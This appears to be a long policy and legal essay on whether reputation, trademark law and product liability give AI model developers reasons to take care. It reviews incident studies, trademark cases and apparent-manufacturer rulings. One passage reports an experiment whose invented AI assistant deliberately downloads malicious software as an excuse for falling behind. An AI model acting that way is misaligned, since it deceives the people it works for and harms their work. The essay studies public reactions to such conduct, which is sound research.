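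The difference between suppliers and deployers of AI is harder to interpret. Companies had warned in advance of 58% of incidents involving systems they supplied to others, but only 24% of those involving systems they merely deployed. Deployers may have less to lose, or they may think an ordinary warning about defective products covers them. Allmendinger and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and add that a supplier can change a system without telling its deployers, which makes the risk harder for them to describe.

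### Bad press and lost money

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that articles using both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% of *Wall Street Journal* coverage in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. This coverage does not necessarily harm the companies involved, because a company can get bad press for an AI failure and keep its customers.

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and collected 68 documented conversations in which a chatbot or similar system misbehaved. It classified each incident by the worst harm to the deployer, which was reputational damage in almost 90% of cases, legal liability in a little over 10%, and financial loss in only two cases. These figures reflect publicity more than financial loss, because the study relied on public reports, which leave out incidents nobody wrote about, and counted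 critical coverage in major international media as severe harm in itself.

The deployers' responses are a better clue to their losses. They changed nothing in 69% of incidents, patched the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%. In most of the incidents where they changed nothing, they were probably not losing many customers. Shutdowns are more serious, because a company that withdraws a product loses whatever it had spent on it, even if every customer stays. The systems that deployers withdrew or urgently changed included the chatbots of the parcel company DPD and of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California.

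Some companies respond by disputing the blame. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the reported responses to 6,893 incident entries and added a category for avoidance and denial to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks. They draw on a theory of crisis communication in which scapegoating is a standard defence. An AI supply chain offers many possible scapegoats. A developer that successfully blames the deployer, or vice versa, reduces its own *a* without making anything safer.

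Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in February 2023 after a promotional video for Bard, its chatbot at the time, contained a factual error that injured nobody. Microsoft had announced a rival chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, and investors may have concluded that Google was falling behind. If so, they were reacting to signs that Google was the weaker competitor rather than penalising it for causing harm.

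The other estimate comes from *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024), which found an average abnormal loss of 21.04% after an AI incident at five American companies. That is more than twelve times the average fall in the British cases, where a regulator had already established misconduct. The figure deserves very little weight as a measure of what an AI failure costs. With only five companies, one collapse could account for most of the average loss. The five also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without incidents, so some of them may have been in trouble already.

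Share prices can't show what failures cost OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private throughout the period Allmendinger and colleagues studied. This gap is serious because the incident databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. For private developers, the useful evidence would be how many subscribers cancel after a failure and how much API spending moves to a rival.

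### Who gets the blame

In RealHarm, Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse by users and 9% to other technical faults. Invented or false information was the most common problem, accounting for more than a third of incidents. They also ran the conversations through ten moderation systems of the kind a deployer might add to its product, and found a significant gap in protection. Deployers therefore took the damage for faults that were largely in the model and that they could only partly filter out.

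That does not prove that developers escape harm. The researchers looked only for harm to deployers, and in some of their best-known cases, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the deployer was also the developer. Reporters also sometimes trace a failure to the developer, as they did to OpenAI in the case of an AI teddy bear.

People may also blame AI in general. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested this in *The AI Double Standard*, in two experiments with American adults. Participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave morally or immorally, and did the same for assistants of its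 kind.

In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the bad behaviour made people think worse of the assistant and of its whole group, to about the same degree for chatbots and human assistants. The second experiment, with 684 participants, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs or all humans. This time, only people who read about a misbehaving AI thought worse of the whole group.

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike because they see them as outsiders. However, the story was invented, and participants rated their attitudes rather than buying anything. The story also gave Ezal no manufacturer. If it had said that IBM made Ezal and OpenAI made a rival assistant, some readers might have distrusted only IBM. The experiments therefore show that blame can spread across the industry, but not how much naming a well-known brand would limit that spread.

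In 2012 the economists Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman published a study of how the American toy recalls of 2007, many of which involved lead paint, affected sales. In the Christmas season after the recalls, the kinds of toys that had been recalled sold unusually badly. So did infant and preschool toys from manufacturers that had recalled nothing. Manufacturers that had recalled one kind of toy did not lose sales disproportionately on their other kinds. Parents seem to have avoided types of toys more than they avoided companies. This counts against the idea that a shared brand puts a company's whole business at stake, and it suggests that careful AI developers could lose sales because of a careless rival's chatbot.

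The economist Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputation offers an explanation for why a group's bad name can last. Customers can see only part of any one seller's record, so they fill in the rest from the record of its group. A seller in a group with a bad name then gains little by behaving well, because customers won't trust it much either way. Some sellers who would have been honest in a better group therefore choose not to be, which keeps the group's name bad. New members can inherit the distrust and suffer from it long after the original offenders have gone.

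The invented safety programme described earlier costs $5 million and cuts a developer's chance of a serious failure by ten percentage points. Suppose that a failure costs the industry $100 million and that customers distrust all 20 developers equally, so the developer at fault loses only $5 million. The programme's expected savings are $500,000 for the developer that pays for it and $10 million for the industry. That developer also loses $5 million whenever another developer has a failure, which it cannot prevent by changing its own model. Developers in this position therefore have a better reason to support common safety rules than to spend money on their own safety programmes.

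Outlets of a single brand can share a reputation. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County in work published in 2009. They found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, because a dirty branch could put customers off the others. But outlets run by franchisees, local owners who pay to use the chain's name, tended to free-ride, since a franchisee that skimps on cleaning keeps the whole saving while the other outlets share the damage. Restaurants also had less incentive to stay clean in areas with fewer repeat customers. Hygiene improved markedly once the county made restaurants display a grade card, so reputation alone had left room for improvement.

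Hosts that serve Granite could free-ride on IBM's name as franchisees can on a restaurant chain's, but the chain has more control because it can choose its franchisees and inspect their kitchens.

### Putting the evidence into the test

*L* is the best-supported term, but only for harm to a company's own customers or investors. If the British figure of 2.31% carried over to AI, a failure that people blamed on a developer would cost it $23 million for every $1 billion of its market value. The $5 million programme would then pay for itself at any developer worth more than about $2.2 billion, provided customers always knew whom to blame. Many AI companies are worth far more than that. The percentage may be too high for the largest of them, because Armour and colleagues found that bigger companies lost a smaller share of their value. A 2.31% loss is also much smaller than the loss implied by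 the earlier assumption that every customer leaves.

The evidence on *a* is much thinner. A regulator, newspaper or incident database had usually already named a company when the researchers began, so their results describe what happens after somebody has assigned the blame. RealHarm suggests that the deployer is often blamed, and the toy recalls and the Ezal experiments suggest that some of the blame falls on the whole industry. If customers traced only one failure in ten to the developer behind a white-labelled product, the developer would have to be worth almost $22 billion for the same programme to pay for itself. None of this work measures Δ*p*. Many failures begin in the model, so developers may be able to prevent a good number of them, but an incident database cannot show how many would have happened anyway.

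If harm to outsiders causes almost no reputational loss, the programme will not recover its cost by protecting the company's reputation, whatever the company's market value and even when everyone knows whose model it was. Most of the financial incentive to take care then has to come from fines and legal liability.

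## Trademark law and the duty to control quality

IBM's name can work as a bond only if the models that carry it have a real connection with IBM. Trademark law protects that connection in two ways. IBM can stop strangers from selling their own models as Granite, and it can lose its rights in the name if it licenses the name to companies it does not supervise. The leading American cases concern doughnuts, wine and spark plugs, but the same rules apply to the name of an AI model.

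### What a trademark promises

Economists usually justify trademarks with two arguments, which Sheff (2013) summarises and then criticises in *Marks, Morals, and Markets*. The first is that a mark lets buyers rely on what they already know about the seller instead of investigating every purchase. The second is that the seller keeps the benefit of any good reputation it earns, because nobody else may use the mark. Without that protection, Klein and Leffler's premium would soon vanish. Sheff doubts that real buyers are as rational as these arguments assume.

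Neither argument requires the product to be good. *Trademark Undefined Behavior*, an essay on open-source software by the lawyer Kyle Mitchell, gives the example of a Logitech computer mouse that breaks after a week. Logitech's reputation suffers, as it should, but nobody has misused a trademark. It would be misuse if another company put Logitech's name on a mouse, even an excellent one, because customers would then credit or blame the wrong company.

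A trademark indicates a consistent source. J. Thomas McCarthy, whose treatise American judges often quote, writes that customers may expect the quality of goods under a mark to be "consistent and predictable", whether that quality is high or low. A developer therefore does not violate trademark law by using its own name to sell models that all give equally reckless medical advice.

### Lending a name without supervision

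For a long time, American courts thought that an owner could not license its name to another business. *Trademark and Franchise Licensing* (Contreras, 2022) describes a 1901 case in which the owner of the name "antiphlogistine", used for a medicinal cream, had licensed it to someone else. The judges held that this showed an intention to abandon the name. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute of 1946, let an owner license a mark to another company if the owner controlled the "nature and quality" of that company's goods. Licensing a mark without such control is called naked licensing, and an owner who does it can lose the mark even without meaning to give it up.

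*Dawn Donut v. Hart's Food Stores* (1959) established a trademark owner's duty to supervise its licensees. Dawn sold doughnut mix to bakers and let some of them sell the finished doughnuts under its name. It sued Hart, a grocery chain, for selling baked goods as "Dawn". Hart replied that Dawn should lose its registration because it had failed to control its bakers. All the judges agreed that an owner must take reasonable steps to detect and prevent misleading uses of its mark by licensees. Judge Lumbard explained that this duty falls on the owner because the public can hardly spot such uses in advance and will be slow to notice them afterwards.

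The judges disagreed about whether Dawn had supervised the bakers. Some bakers had signed contracts to use the mix as directed, but the contracts set up no inspections, and other bakers had no written agreement. The evidence of supervision came from two salesmen who called on customers. One could observe a baker's work only when he could get into the shop, and Lumbard wondered whether he knew enough about the mix to judge it. Dawn had also let one baker sell doughnuts made from another company's mix in Dawn packaging. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Dawn had enough control, and Dawn kept its registration. Lumbard dissented on this point. Dawn still failed to stop Hart, for the separate reason that the two sold to shoppers in different areas.

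The owner did lose its mark in *Barcamerica v. Tyfield* (2002), which Contreras reprints at length. Barcamerica owned the mark "Leonardo Da Vinci" for wine. In 1988 it let Renaissance Vineyards use the name for five years or 4,000 cases, whichever came first, in exchange for $2,500. A year later it granted Renaissance an exclusive licence with no end date. Neither agreement mentioned quality. When Barcamerica tried to stop an Italian winery and its American importer, Tyfield, from using the name, the two companies argued that Barcamerica had abandoned the mark.

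Barcamerica's head, George Barca, testified that he had occasionally tasted the wine and had relied on Renaissance's world-famous winemaker. But he could not say when or how often he had tasted it, and the winemaker had died. Barcamerica also argued that the public had not been deceived because the wine was good. The judges called this irrelevant and ruled that Barcamerica had forfeited the mark because it had played no meaningful part in holding the wine to any standard, "good, bad, or otherwise". They would have expected Barca, or an expert he chose, to sample an adequate number of bottles each year.

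A case about an online community is closer to how open-weight models spread. The Freecycle Network was a non-profit organisation whose local groups helped people give away unwanted things. Lisanne Abraham started a group in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2003 and asked the network's founder for a logo. He emailed back that she could take one from the website, "just don't use it for commercial purposes". Two years later the network ordered the group to stop using the name and had Yahoo shut down the group's online forum, and the group went to court.

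In *FreecycleSunnyvale v. The Freecycle Network*, Judge Callahan (2010) found that the network had no contractual right to control how the group used the name, had not exercised control in practice, and could not reasonably have relied on the group's own standards. The email gave the network no right to inspect anything, and its ban on commercial use had nothing to do with quality. The network did require items to be free, legal and suitable for all ages, but it adopted that rule after the Sunnyvale group had started, and local moderators interpreted it as they liked. The network and the group also had no long working relationship that might have justified trust. The network argued that a low standard of control should be enough because its services were harmless and people expected them to vary from place to place. Callahan did not need to decide how low the standard could go, because the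 network had set no quality requirements, and it lost its rights in the name.

A developer could make the same mistake. If IBM let anyone sell a derivative as "Granite" provided they avoided a list of forbidden uses, but never checked whether they did, it would have little more evidence of quality control than the Freecycle Network had. Meta runs some of this risk by requiring the makers of Llama derivatives to put "Llama" in their models' names.

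### How much control is enough

Critics of the rule can point to owners who kept their marks with hardly any supervision. Contreras cites two brothers who had run the Taco Cabana restaurants together for about eight years before they split the business. The judges let them rely on each other's standards without formal inspections. In another case, Exxon had settled disputes over its interlocking XX logo by letting other companies temporarily keep using similar marks, with no quality conditions. It kept its rights because the challenger had not shown that the logo had lost its significance to the public. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that courts generally try to find some quality control even in informal relationships. Calboli (2025) writes in *Trademark licensing between differences and convergence* that the requirements have become more flexible in recent decades.

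Licensing contracts can require equally little quality control. Contreras contrasts two common clauses. The stronger requires the licensee to submit samples and get written approval before selling anything. The weaker has the licensee promise to match the owner's standards, but it doesn't define those standards or provide any way to check that they are met.

Challengers must also meet a demanding standard of proof, and they are seldom ordinary customers. In the doughnut, wine and recycling cases, the challenger was fighting the owner over the challenger's own use of the name. An owner that licenses its name carelessly but never tries to stop anyone else from using it may go years without a judge examining its licences.

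Owners may respond to the threat of losing a trademark even if courts rarely carry it out. Forfeiture is severe because a company that loses its mark can no longer stop rivals from using the name, and so loses much of the premium the name earned. Most American trademark licences now include quality clauses, although the law does not strictly require them, and some owners use these clauses. Between 2011 and 2014, an owner whose licence required advance approval of products and advertising rejected 41 of more than 500 requests from a clothing company. These refusals are only modest evidence that the threat of forfeiture influences owners, because an owner with a valuable brand has commercial reasons to be selective whatever trademark law requires.

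The threat of losing a trademark may also lead its owner to refuse a licence. In 2019 the rock band Guns N' Roses sued a Colorado brewery over a beer called Guns 'N' Rosé, and the brewery renamed it Rosé for Daze. Hemel and Ouellette (2021), in *Trademark Law Pluralism*, suggest that without this threat the band might have licensed its name for a share of the profits. They argue that a licence would have put the trademark at risk because the band could hardly oversee a brewery a thousand miles away, but they admit that it may have had other reasons to refuse. Legal scholars such as Richard Posner count such lost deals as a drawback of the quality-control rule.

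A refusal can be good for safety. If a developer cannot supervise a licensee, buyers are better off without a name that suggests it did. Hemel and Ouellette also point out that a careless licence harms outsiders. If bands lent their names to any brewery that asked, drinkers would learn that a band's name on a can means nothing. That would hurt bands such as Pelican, which helps make the beers that carry its name. Developers who supervise their licensees could suffer in the same way if others lent out their model names freely.

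Marquette Law School summarises a different test proposed by the legal scholar Irene Calboli. Judges would look more at the quality of the licensed goods and less at how closely the owner had supervised the licensee. Barcamerica might have kept its mark under this test, since nobody disputed that the wine was good. The test suits wine better than AI models, because a judge can taste a wine but, like a bank, could not find a model's rare failures by testing it. A judge could more easily establish whether the developer had inspected the licensee's tests and could withdraw the name.

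All of this is American law. Calboli compared legal systems and found that common-law countries have traditionally required trademark owners to monitor quality for the sake of consumers, while civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe, treat quality more as a matter of protecting the owner's property. A developer that sells worldwide therefore cannot assume the same duty applies everywhere.

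### When an altered product may keep its name

Someone who repairs or changes a product may want to keep its original name on it without a licence from the maker. The Supreme Court considered this in *Champion Spark Plug v. Sanders* (1947). Sanders's business reconditioned used Champion spark plugs and sold them with "Champion" still on them. The boxes said the plugs had been renewed, but the word "Renewed" on the plugs themselves was in small blue letters on black and sometimes almost illegible. The lower courts found that this misled buyers, and Champion wanted its name taken off the plugs.

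The Supreme Court let the name stay. Justice Douglas compared the plugs to a second-hand Ford, which remains a Ford after a mechanic has reground the valves and replaced the piston rings. The reconditioned plugs did not perform as well as new ones, but people expect that of second-hand goods and usually pay less for them. Champion could still insist on full disclosure, which would let buyers tell who had made a plug and who had worked on it since. Sanders's business had to bake "Repaired" or "Used" onto each plug in a clearly visible, contrasting colour. The packaging could give the original make and type number only if it also made clear that Sanders's business had reconditioned the plugs and gave the business's name and address.

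Douglas also said that some repairs might be so extensive or so basic that the original name would be a misnomer, even with "used" or "repaired" beside it. These repairs did not go that far, because they did not give the plugs a new design and only restored them as far as possible to their original condition.

Of the altered copies of Granite, the quantized (compressed) one seems most like the reconditioned plug. It may perform a little worse, but it is still recognisably IBM's model, and a label could state who compressed it. Fine-tuned copies are harder to classify because fine-tuning is usually meant to change how the model behaves. A version that no longer refuses dangerous requests has lost a safeguard that IBM deliberately trained into it, so "repaired Granite" would be a poor description. It is uncertain where a court would draw the line between these cases.

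Careless handling can also matter when nobody has redesigned the product. Contreras describes a dispute in Puerto Rico over Perugina chocolates. Nestlé sold chocolates made in Italy, which it refrigerated and tested in a laboratory. A rival imported chocolates made in Venezuela under the same name, left them in an airport cooler overnight and opened random boxes the next morning to check whether the chocolates had melted. The difference in quality control was one reason the judges thought a ban on the Venezuelan imports was justified. IBM might make a similar argument against a host whose faulty settings made its model perform worse. The comparison is imperfect, because the chocolates came from different factories, whereas the host would be running IBM's own weights.

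### Saying truthfully what a product is based on

Douglas relied on an earlier case about a company that used Coty's face powder in its own products and sold Coty's perfume in smaller bottles. In that case, Justice Holmes wrote that a trademark is not so sacred as to prevent the word from "being used to tell the truth". American lawyers now call it nominative use when someone mentions a mark to refer to its owner's product, as a software firm does when it says its assistant runs on Granite. Descriptive fair use, which Beebe (2015) discusses in *Defenses and Limitations*, is different because it lets a seller use a word to describe its own goods, as a kitchen firm does when it says it sells granite worktops.

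The best-known test comes from a 1992 case in which the pop group New Kids on the Block sued two newspapers for using its name in readers' polls, and lost. Under that test, people may use someone else's mark if they could not readily identify the product without it, use no more of it than they need, and do nothing to suggest that the owner sponsors or endorses them. Courts in other parts of the United States apply somewhat different versions.

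The maker of a medical derivative could therefore write "fine-tuned from IBM's Granite 3.1" on its model card without asking IBM. Calling the derivative "IBM Granite Medical" would be much riskier, because hospitals might think IBM had made or approved it. Companies also argue over less obvious cases. Amazon's cloud business copied the code of Elastic's search software, Elasticsearch, to make a rival called OpenSearch, and Elastic sued over how Amazon presented its service to customers. According to Mitchell, the settlement made Amazon use "Elasticsearch" less and "OpenSearch" more.

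A host does not need a trademark licence to say truthfully that it serves a model, so such statements create no duty for the trademark owner to supervise the host. IBM does not endanger its trademark if it fails to inspect the hosts that advertise Granite, however many there are. Trademark law will therefore do little to make IBM check how they run the model.

Truthful mentions also raise the chance that people blame the developer (*a* in the incentive test) without giving it any more power to prevent the failure. In the spark plug decision, the court treated full disclosure as all the protection a manufacturer deserves, which assumes that buyers who know about an alteration will not blame the manufacturer for its effects. That assumption is less reasonable for a language model than for a worn spark plug, because a user who reads "based on Granite" and gets a dangerous answer usually cannot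 tell whether IBM's training or the later fine-tuning caused it.

### Free code and a reserved name

Open-source software projects have long dealt with this by giving away the code while keeping control of the name. For example, the non-profit Mozilla lets anyone copy and change most of the code of its Firefox web browser under the Mozilla Public License, but points out that this licence grants no right to use its trademarks. Anyone who wants to distribute the browser as Firefox must either leave it unaltered or have a written agreement with Mozilla. An early draft of Mozilla's trademark policy (Mozilla, 2009) gave the example of someone misleadingly claiming to distribute Firefox when they were distributing a modified version.

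In practice the rule allows some changes. Mozilla's *Open Source Distributions*, a policy for people who include Firefox in free operating systems, generally allows minimal changes that affect neither security nor the user's experience, such as those needed to run the browser on another system. Larger changes may need written approval. Developers who want more freedom can choose a new name. The makers of the free operating system Debian called their version Iceweasel for about ten years, partly because they did not want to submit their changes to Mozilla for approval.

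Mozilla has told users that it must enforce its trademark rights strictly to keep them valid. Mitchell thinks owners often exaggerate this need. Owners must keep some control over how licensees use a mark, but they do not have to challenge every mention of it by a third party, and many such mentions are lawful.

Developers of open-weight models can use the same arrangement. IBM released Granite 3.1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and sell the model but does not grant permission to use IBM's trademarks, except for "reasonable and customary use in describing the origin" of the work. IBM can therefore license its name separately to companies that agree to testing or inspection. The more those companies value the name, the more care IBM can demand in return. A host that competes for cautious business customers might accept a yearly audit in exchange for calling itself an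 official Granite provider. But someone who fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards has little use for IBM's approval and can pick another name.

### What a name rule can do for safety

When IBM makes the seller of a dangerous derivative drop the Granite name, it protects its reputation from failures it could not have prevented. This helps keep the reputation bond tied to IBM's own conduct. If IBM licenses the name instead, the threat of forfeiture gives it a reason to inspect the licensee, and inspections may prevent some failures. But trademark law requires consistent quality rather than safety, so a licensee whose product was as unreliable as IBM's own would meet the standard.

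Trademark law does not let a developer stop a harmful product sold under another name. If a criminal fine-tunes IBM's Granite model to write fraudulent emails and sells the result as "MailWizard", IBM has no trademark claim, because the criminal has not used its mark. Trademark law also does not require a bank that offers a white-labelled assistant built on Granite to mention IBM.

Renaming derivative models can make faults harder to trace. Suppose IBM's Granite model had a weakness from its original training that exposed customers' data, and fifty derivatives inherited it. If these had new names and did not mention their origin, their users might not realise that a warning about Granite applied to them. IBM would also escape some blame it deserved. Trademark law allows the makers of these derivatives to state truthfully where their models came from, but does not require it.

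Trademark remedies are also designed mainly for disputes between businesses. Champion won an order about labels but received none of Sanders's profits. Barcamerica lost its trademark, but the wine's buyers received nothing. A patient who follows dangerous advice from a model sold under a licensed name would need a different kind of claim to recover money from the name's owner.

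## When lending a name brings liability for harm

A patient injured by a medical chatbot called "Granite" might want compensation from IBM even if another company built and sold the chatbot. Product liability law sometimes allows this through the apparent manufacturer rule, which treats a company as the maker of a product it presents as its own. Many American courts excuse a company that licensed its name unless it also helped to design, make or distribute the product. In the European Union the name alone is enough for liability, so a developer has more reason there to check what other companies do under its name.

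### From house labels to licensed names

In the early twentieth century, an American shop that sold another company's faulty product was liable for a customer's injury only if it had altered the product, broken an express promise about it or otherwise caused the injury, according to the history in the Supreme Court of Washington's *Rublee v. Carrier Corporation* (2018). Judges then made an exception for sellers that put their own labels on other companies' goods. In a 1936 case, someone swallowed broken glass from a sealed can of milk labelled "Swift & Co." Another company had made the milk for Swift, but Swift was liable as the manufacturer because it had sold the milk as its own.

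The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, included this rule in its Restatements of Torts, which summarise the law and which courts may adopt. Under section 400 of the Second Restatement (1965), anyone who "puts out as his own product" something that another company made has the same liability as the maker. According to the comments, a name can mislead users into thinking either that the company made the product itself, or that it had the product properly made and is vouching for it with its reputation. The second case is very close to a reputation bond, except that a court can order the company to pay.

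Section 402A of the same Restatement made the rule almost unnecessary for shops. It imposed strict liability on all commercial sellers, which means that an injured person must show that the product was dangerously defective and caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. A shop was now liable for injuries caused by any such product it sold, whatever the label. The rule still mattered for companies that licensed their names but sold nothing themselves.

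Courts treated trademark licensors inconsistently, as the Massachusetts Appeals Court describes in *Lou v. Otis Elevator Company* (2010). Some held a licensor liable if it had exercised substantial control over production. Others required little or no involvement, because buyers would rely on the trademark as an assurance of quality. In Pennsylvania, for example, Caterpillar's name was prominent on a forklift that overturned, so a worker could sue the company even though a subsidiary had made the machine. Still other courts refused to hold a licensor liable when it had little part in making the product.

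The Third Restatement (1998) adopted the last group's position. Under comment d to its section 14, a company that merely licenses its trademark is not liable, even if buyers might assume that it made the product, unless it participates "substantially in the design, manufacture, or distribution" of the licensee's goods. In terms of the incentive test, liability depends on attribution (*a*) under the older rule and on control (Δ*p*) under the newer one.

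### The RIDGID nail gun

Oscar Hernandez was using a nail gun when, by his account, it fell to the ground and shot a nail into his chest. The gun and its packaging prominently displayed RIDGID, a trademark of the Ridge Tool Company. Ridge had not designed, made or sold the gun. It had licensed the name, through its parent company, to the hardware chain Home Depot, which had other companies design and make the gun and then sold it.

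Hernandez sued both Ridge and Home Depot. The federal judge dismissed his negligence and breach of warranty claims against Ridge, but could find no Nevada precedent on the strict liability claim. The judge therefore sent Nevada's highest court a certified question, which is a way for a federal court to ask a state court about that state's law. The judge asked whether Nevada imposes strict liability on a company whose only involvement with a defective product was to license a trademark that the product and packaging prominently displayed.

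In *Hernandez v. The Home Depot, Inc* (2025), a majority of the Supreme Court of Nevada adopted the Third Restatement's rule and held that a company is not liable for a defective product merely because it licensed its name. Justice Cadish began with a principle that Nevada's courts had followed since 1966, that liability should fall where it will most effectively reduce the dangers of defective products. She reasoned that a company that only licenses its name typically cannot remove a hazard from something it does not design, make or sell, so making it pay would do little for safety. Cadish added that strict liability for sellers already gave injured consumers the remedy that section 400 had been meant to provide. Hernandez could still pursue Home Depot and the companies that made the gun.

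Under the ruling, a licensor that takes a substantial part in designing, manufacturing or distributing a product can still face strict liability. The ruling also does not prevent other claims against licensors, such as negligence.

The majority's argument is persuasive if the licensor could not have had more control. But Ridge had some choice, because a company with a valuable name can insist on approving samples before a licensee sells anything. If liability depends on how much control the licensor has taken, it gives the licensor no reason to take more.

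Justice Bell made a similar point in a dissent that Justice Pickering joined. Bell quoted the same principle about reducing hazards, drew the opposite conclusion from it, and gave three policy reasons for holding licensors liable.

Bell's first reason was the incentive to keep products safe. A trusted name helps a faulty product reach more people, and the licensor earns money from this. Bell warned that under the majority's rule, a company tired of lawsuits could stop manufacturing, license its trademark and collect fees without being liable for the products. Bell did not think liability would be unfair to a careful licensor, because the licensor could charge a higher fee for the risk and try to recover its losses from a licensee at fault.

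Bell's second concern was that consumers reasonably rely on names. The dissent includes a photograph of the packaging, and Bell thought no buyer could tell from it that Ridge had merely granted a licence. Ridge's own engineer had told the federal court that the trades knew the brand for its "dependable and reliable performance". Bell's third concern was compensation, because the companies that made a product may be abroad, hard to trace or unable to pay, while the company named on the box is easy to find.

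The last concern mattered little in Hernandez's case because he could sue a very large American retailer. It would matter much more to someone injured by a chatbot from a small software firm with few assets. Bell's warning about incentives applies in both cases, although it rests on reasoning about how licensors would behave, not on evidence.

### The Otis escalator

In October 1998 a department store escalator in China trapped the hand of Kevin Lou, a four-year-old visiting from Massachusetts. It dragged him a considerable distance and almost completely severed his hand. The only name on the escalator was Otis, embossed in metal at the top and bottom. A joint venture between the American company Otis and two Chinese companies had made the escalator and used the name under licence.

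Otis had done much more than lend its name. In a second agreement, it committed to supply the joint venture with product designs, manufacturing methods, inspection procedures and quality standards, and to help renovate the factory. A German subsidiary of Otis made key components for that model of escalator. Otis also assigned managers to the factory, including some responsible for escalator production. A jury awarded the family $3.35 million, and interest added $3.3 million.

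Otis appealed, arguing that it had not sold the escalator. The Appeals Court of Massachusetts upheld the verdict because a licensor that participates substantially in making a dangerous product is liable for its own part in putting it on the market. Otis also argued that the judges were ignoring the legal separation between it and the joint venture. They replied that they were holding Otis responsible for its own actions.

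Otis had won a similar case in Connecticut in 2003. The claimant relied on the Otis name on an elevator but offered no evidence that Otis had helped to make or market it, so the judge refused to hold Otis liable as an apparent manufacturer. The two cases had opposite results because of what each claimant could prove about Otis's involvement.

### When buyers' beliefs decide

Courts in some states still consider what the name would lead people to believe. Vernon Rublee, a machinist at Puget Sound Naval Shipyard, was exposed to insulation cement that contained asbestos and died of an asbestos-related cancer in 2015. Quigley had made the cement. The drug company Pfizer bought Quigley in 1968, and Pfizer's name then appeared on the bags. Advertisements showed the two companies' logos side by side above the words "Manufacturers of Refractories" (heat-resistant materials).

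Pfizer argued that the shipyard's purchasing staff knew they were buying from Quigley. A Maryland court had accepted much the same argument in 2016 in a case about a steel company. The Supreme Court of Washington instead asked whether an ordinary, reasonable consumer could have inferred that Pfizer made the cement and relied on its reputation as an assurance of quality. The judges thought the evidence could support either answer, so they sent the case back for trial. Their decision concerned claims that predate a 1981 state law, but that law also treats a company as a manufacturer if it "holds itself out" as one.

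The outcome of an AI case could depend on whether the court considers who purchasers think made the product or who users think made it. A hospital's purchasing department knows which software firm built its chatbot, but a patient sees only the names on the screen.

Small print may not help the company much either. According to the comments on section 400, a casual reader is likely to rely on the most prominent name and miss a qualification beside it. The company is safe if the label clearly identifies the real maker and states that the company only distributes or sells the goods. A developer could hardly claim to be only the distributor or seller of a product that runs on its model.

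Rublee's case also supports Bell's worry about compensation. More than 160,000 people brought asbestos claims against Quigley, which filed for bankruptcy in 2004. A court order then directed these claimants to a trust fund and blocked claims based on Pfizer's ownership or control of Quigley, but not claims based on Pfizer's name.

Bell's three reasons came from Franklyn's *The Apparent Manufacturer Doctrine, Trademark Licensors and the Third Restatement of Torts* (1999). Franklyn argued that the Third Restatement misdescribed the law, because a substantial number of courts had applied the older rule to licensors. He proposed holding a licensor liable if it leads consumers to believe that it made the product or controlled the standards for making it. The injured person would have to show that a reasonable consumer would have relied on the name in this way. The court would then presume that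 the actual consumer did, unless the licensor proved otherwise.

One objection is that people often know a famous name is only decoration. Few people who buy a Coca-Cola beach towel think Coca-Cola checked the stitching. Franklyn accepts that consumers don't always expect a licensor to set standards, and his test would excuse the licensor when it would be unreasonable to rely on it to do so. The test would work less well for AI, because users may have no settled idea of what "built with Granite" implies about IBM's involvement.

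Franklyn would also exempt a licensor from liability if it showed that the actual manufacturer could be sued in the state and could afford to pay. This avoids duplicate lawsuits and insurance, and gives licensors a reason to choose partners with money or good insurance. Such partners have their own reason to take care because they have something to lose. But once IBM had found a solvent partner, the rule would give it no further reason to inspect the partner's work.

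### In Europe the name is enough

The European rule began with a 1985 directive, which defined a producer to include anyone who presents himself as one by putting his name or trademark on a product. The EU's highest court considered whether a licensor must do anything more to count as a producer in a case about a coffee machine that caught fire in Finland the day after its owner bought it. The insurer, Fennia, paid the owner €58,879.10 and then tried to recover the money from Philips, which said it was not the producer. A Philips subsidiary, Saeco, had made the machine in Romania, and both the Philips and Saeco logos were on it.

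In *Keskinäinen Vakuutusyhtiö Fennia v Koninklijke Philips NV* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that putting its name on a product, or letting someone else do so, is enough to make a company liable, even if it took no part in manufacture. The court reasoned that liability is justified because the company uses its reputation to make the product more attractive.

The Finnish court had suggested that the producer should be the person best placed to prevent the damage, which is close to the Nevada majority's reasoning. The European judges considered it irrelevant who was best placed, because several companies can be producers of one product. Those companies are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can divide the cost later. Consumers should not have to find out which company made the product.

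The judges went further in a case about a Ford car whose airbag failed in an accident in Italy in December 2001. Ford's German company had built the car, and Ford Italia had supplied it to the dealer without physically putting any name on it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Liability for defective products* (2024), a supplier can still count as a producer if its name, or a distinctive part of it, matches both the manufacturer's name and the trademark on the product, because the shared name helps it win customers' confidence. On this reasoning, a local IBM subsidiary that supplied an IBM-branded model could be liable even if its American parent had done all the branding.

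### Whether the law rewards looking away

Under American law, a trademark owner that never checks its licensees' goods risks losing the mark for naked licensing, while one that takes a large part in making them risks liability for injuries. *Lou v. Otis Elevator Co* (2010), from the law firm Finnegan's newsletter, called the verdict in that case a "stark example" of the danger for licensors that participate substantially in manufacture. After the Philips ruling in Europe, by contrast, Leiden Law Blog's *Trade mark proprietor liable for defective product* recommended that licensors keep strict control over the quality of their licensees' products.

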